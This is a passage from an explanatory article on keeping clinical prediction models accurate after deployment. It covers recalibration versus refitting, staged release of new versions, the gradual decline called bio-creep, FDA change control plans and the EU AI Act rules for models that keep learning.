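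The owner can also re-estimate every coefficient, or start again and choose new inputs. For a logistic regression with six inputs, the updates estimate one number (the intercept), two (the intercept and slope) or seven (all coefficients), while choosing new inputs means searching through dozens of candidates. At the later death rate, a window of 2,000 New York patients contained about 220 deaths. That is plenty for estimating one or two numbers, but a method that searches many candidates could choose some that predict death only by chance. Feng and colleagues note that a complex update can correct a complex change but is also more sensitive to noise. They add that simple updates are often highly effective because medical data accumulate slowly.

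### Why a small update is less likely to adopt a temporary correlation

At the end of quarter 4, the hospital with two doors still uses the model that follows sign S. If it recalibrates that model on quarter 4's records, it gets a = 0 and b = 1, because S still matches the outcome 75% of the time, so the model stays the same. Recalibration cannot add the door to the model, because it uses only the old prediction, which ignores the door. The hospital misses the 90% accuracy it could have had during the building work, but avoids the fall to 50% afterwards.

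The protection comes from leaving the door out of the model, and a small number of parameters is not enough on its own. If the hospital revised the model by adding a single term for the door, that term would get a weight of 2.20, the same as in a full refit. Owners who revise a model should therefore have a reason, such as the opening of the short-stay ward, for each input they allow to change.

Recalibration is much less useful once a model has learned a temporary correlation. Suppose the hospital had refitted its model on quarter 4 and then recalibrated it on quarter 5, after the building work. The best slope would be about 0.19. The model's confidence would drop from 96% to 65% when S and the door agree, and from 75% to 55% when they disagree. But its yes-or-no answers would not change, so it would still be right only half the time. The hospital would need to refit it or go back to the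 earlier version. Recalibration would not have fixed the Boston intensive care models either, because it could not have made them read heart rate from a new column.

A corrected intercept can also reflect a temporary change. If deaths fall for two months and then return to their old level, a correction based on those months will make the next predictions too low. But this error shifts everyone's predicted odds by the same factor, and the next correction can reverse it.

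A reasonable rule is to update the intercept first and make a larger change only if the model is still outside its limits. In New York, updating the intercept alone brought the overall ICI below 0.03 for all three models. A formal version of this rule is a closed testing procedure, which picks the simplest update that does not fit significantly worse than a full refit. Levy and colleagues note that the procedure needs more data than recalibration does.

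### Releasing a new version

Any update larger than a recalibration needs a careful release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, lists many of the relevant checks in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). A complete procedure might run like this:

1. **Set the criteria first.** Before training, the owner writes down what the new version must achieve and sets aside test records that the developers cannot see. If the version fails, the owner records the failure and doesn't release it.

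2. **Compare both versions on later patients.** Both versions score the same patients, all of whom arrived after the training data ended. Only the patients on whom they disagree can show which is more accurate. If the versions disagree about 10% of patients and the new one is right in 60% of those cases, the hospital needs about 1,000 patients, and so 100 disagreements, before the result is just distinguishable from chance.

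3. **Compare them on several past periods.** In the two-door example, this test revealed that the door model's advantage was recent. If the new version was trained on the full history, the owner has to refit it without each period before testing on that period. Feng and colleagues also suggest replaying the whole updating method on old records, to see whether it forgets useful patterns and how much old data it needs.

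4. **Check subgroups and individual answers.** The new version should not gain accuracy overall by losing it for one group of patients, or gain sensitivity at an unacceptable cost in false alarms. The owner also measures the flip rate here.

5. **Run the new version silently.** It scores live patients, but staff see only the current version's output. This can reveal faults in the live data, such as the incomplete medication histories at Michigan.

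6. **Release it in stages.** One ward or hospital starts using the new version while the others keep the old one. Because both are in use during the same weeks, a new virus variant or a change of season is less likely to look like an effect of the update. The comparison is fairer if the owner picks the first wards at random.

7. **Keep version records.** Each stored prediction carries the number of the version that made it, and the owner keeps that version and a description of its training data. Staff can see the version number and know what has changed.

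8. **Be ready to roll back.** The old version stays installed, and the owner decides in advance which results would bring it back.

Running the new version silently cannot show how it would affect outcomes, because the current version is still the one influencing them. Rolling back restores the old model but not the records, which may now contain outcomes that the withdrawn version altered. The owner can use the version numbers to find those records before the next retraining.

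The procedure is also slow. When the outcome takes 28 days to observe, a month of silent running and a month of staged release take about four months to evaluate. The delta variant was dominant in New York for only six months. Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier outcome for warning signs, such as survival to day 5 for a model that predicts survival to day 30. An owner could also use a shorter procedure for small recalibrations, because they cannot introduce a new input or change how the model ranks patients.

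The hospital can't learn from any of the statistical tests that a building project is about to end. In *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) recommend a team of clinicians and technical staff who track planned changes, such as new guidelines or software, and work out which models each change will affect. This takes a lot of expert time, and the team will miss some changes. User complaints are the last resort, because by the time staff complain, patients may already have been harmed and those staff may have stopped trusting the model.

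Feng and colleagues point out that the manufacturer of a commercial model can learn from many hospitals at once but has a conflict of interest when it monitors its own product. They expect hospitals to make local adjustments and manufacturers to make the larger revisions. A local adjustment would often be a recalibration, which a hospital can fit using its own patients' data.

### How acceptable updates can add up to a bad model

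Suppose a hospital accepts any update that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the current version. A small loss can be worth accepting if the new version is faster or works with more equipment. If the original model is 85% accurate and each update loses 0.8 points, every update passes, but the model is 77% accurate after ten updates. This gradual decline is called bio-creep.

Bio-creep can happen even if the hospital approves only updates that seem better. A test at the 5% level will sometimes pass an update that improves nothing, and with 20 such updates the chance of approving at least one is 64%. Some of the approved updates will be slightly worse than the versions they replace, and each then becomes the standard for the next comparison. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports that bio-creep occurred regularly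 in simulations of approval rules that did not limit the rate of mistaken approvals. Two rules that limited this rate controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

Comparing each update with a fixed reference version stops the losses from adding up. In the example, the first update scores 84.2% and passes. The second scores 83.4%, which is 1.6 points below the original, so the hospital rejects it. Apart from errors in the tests, the total loss cannot exceed one point, however many updates follow.

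The hospital has to test the new and original versions on the same recent patients, so drift can lower the original's score. If the original has fallen to 78% while the current version scores 84%, a new version that scores 77.5% would pass the comparison with the original. The hospital therefore needs to compare each update with the current version as well. FDA recommends both comparisons. A minimum score that doesn't depend on either version would add protection.

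Neither comparison would have stopped the hospital's model from using the door. On quarter 4's patients, the refitted model beats the original version, which is also the current one, by 15 points. Testing against a reference prevents a slow loss of quality, but it doesn't catch a temporary correlation, because that looks like a sudden gain.

### The US predetermined change control plan

Feng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that FDA required manufacturers to leave approved algorithms unchanged. Congress changed the law in December of that year. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without seeking authorisation again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI. Brown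 and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that it came out on 18 August 2025. FDA's website still listed it as final in early 2026. Manufacturers may follow its recommendations or use another approach that meets the law.

A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and gives the criteria that each change must meet.
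- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The December 2024 edition explains in detail which changes qualify. A manufacturer can plan to retrain a model on new data of the same kind, from the same population, to improve its accuracy. It can add compatible equipment, such as another make of scanner, and make limited additions to the inputs. It can also improve the model for a group within the population that FDA has authorised. The device must keep its intended use, and FDA prefers a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

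In one hypothetical example, a patient monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. The manufacturer can release a retrained model that meets these criteria. If the model also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer cannot advertise that ability without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing it.

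In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answer) from the one in the plan. The retraining then needs a new submission, even though the plan lists it. This rule would matter for conditions such as sepsis, where the way hospitals record the outcome can itself drift.

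The FDA will consider plans in which software installs updates without human review, but it describes them as more complex, advises manufacturers to discuss them early, and suggests limiting what the software may change. For a survival model like the one in New York, a manufacturer might let the software adjust the intercept as long as the predicted odds of death stay between half and double those of the authorised version. The overall odds of death fell by about 59% between the early and later New York patients, so a correction of that size would have gone to a person for review. The limit should be measured from the authorised version, because a limit on each update alone would let small changes add up to a large one.

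The law also sets a fixed reference for comparing devices. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. A later version can serve as the reference only after FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

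How often manufacturers use these plans for retraining is less clear. The December 2024 guidance gives no count of authorised devices that retrain, and all of its examples are hypothetical, so it is evidence only of what FDA may allow.

The plans also offer limited protection against temporary correlations. FDA asks manufacturers how newer records will supplement or replace older ones, so that test results represent current patients. This is sensible when a change is permanent, but if the newest records replace all the older ones, the test set will contain the same temporary correlation as the training data. A manufacturer could avoid this by including tests on data from several past periods in the protocol.

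### The European rules on systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act classifies many medical systems as high-risk. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The FDA's 2024 guidance addresses bias in new data but has no separate rule on feedback loops.

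Article 43(4) resembles the American plan. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must pass another after any substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the developer determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. An owner who later discovers that a model needs a different kind of update cannot rely on this exception.

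The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's original proposal set the later date for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

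### Locked or adaptive models

The main argument for locking a model is that patients receive the version that someone tested. Every update might make the model worse, and Feng and colleagues explain that many mathematical guarantees for continual updating ensure only that the changing model will do better than the original on average over several years. A model could meet that standard and still do badly for one group of patients, or for everyone during one winter. Retraining can also create feedback loops. Feng and colleagues cite predictive policing, where a model retrained on recorded crime can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate.

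But conditions in a hospital still change after its software is locked. Within two years, using the locked New York models was doing more harm than good at many cutoffs. A locked model needs monitoring as much as an adaptive one does, and its owner needs a way to correct or withdraw it.

Supporters of adaptive models argue that regular updates shorten the time patients depend on an outdated model. Updates can also make a model better than the original. Davis and colleagues add that automatic monitoring and updating can free specialists to work on the models that most need attention, which matters in a hospital with dozens of models.

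There is little evidence for this from live medical use. In 2022, Feng and colleagues found very few studies of continual monitoring and updating on medical data, and most of those were simulations or tests on one private dataset. Real updates were mostly one-off corrections. The New York study supports frequent correction, but almost all of the benefit came from adjusting the overall level of risk, so it gives little support for letting a model relearn how its predictors relate to the outcome every few weeks.

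For a medical model, it seems best to lock the inputs and their weights between reviewed releases and let the intercept, and perhaps the slope, adapt within fixed limits. This would have handled the fall in COVID-19 deaths and kept the east door out of the hospital's model. It would be a poor choice for the weekly influenza model, which had to change the weights of its search terms. It also fails under contamination bias, because automatic updates to the intercept would lower the predictions for patients who are still at high risk without treatment.
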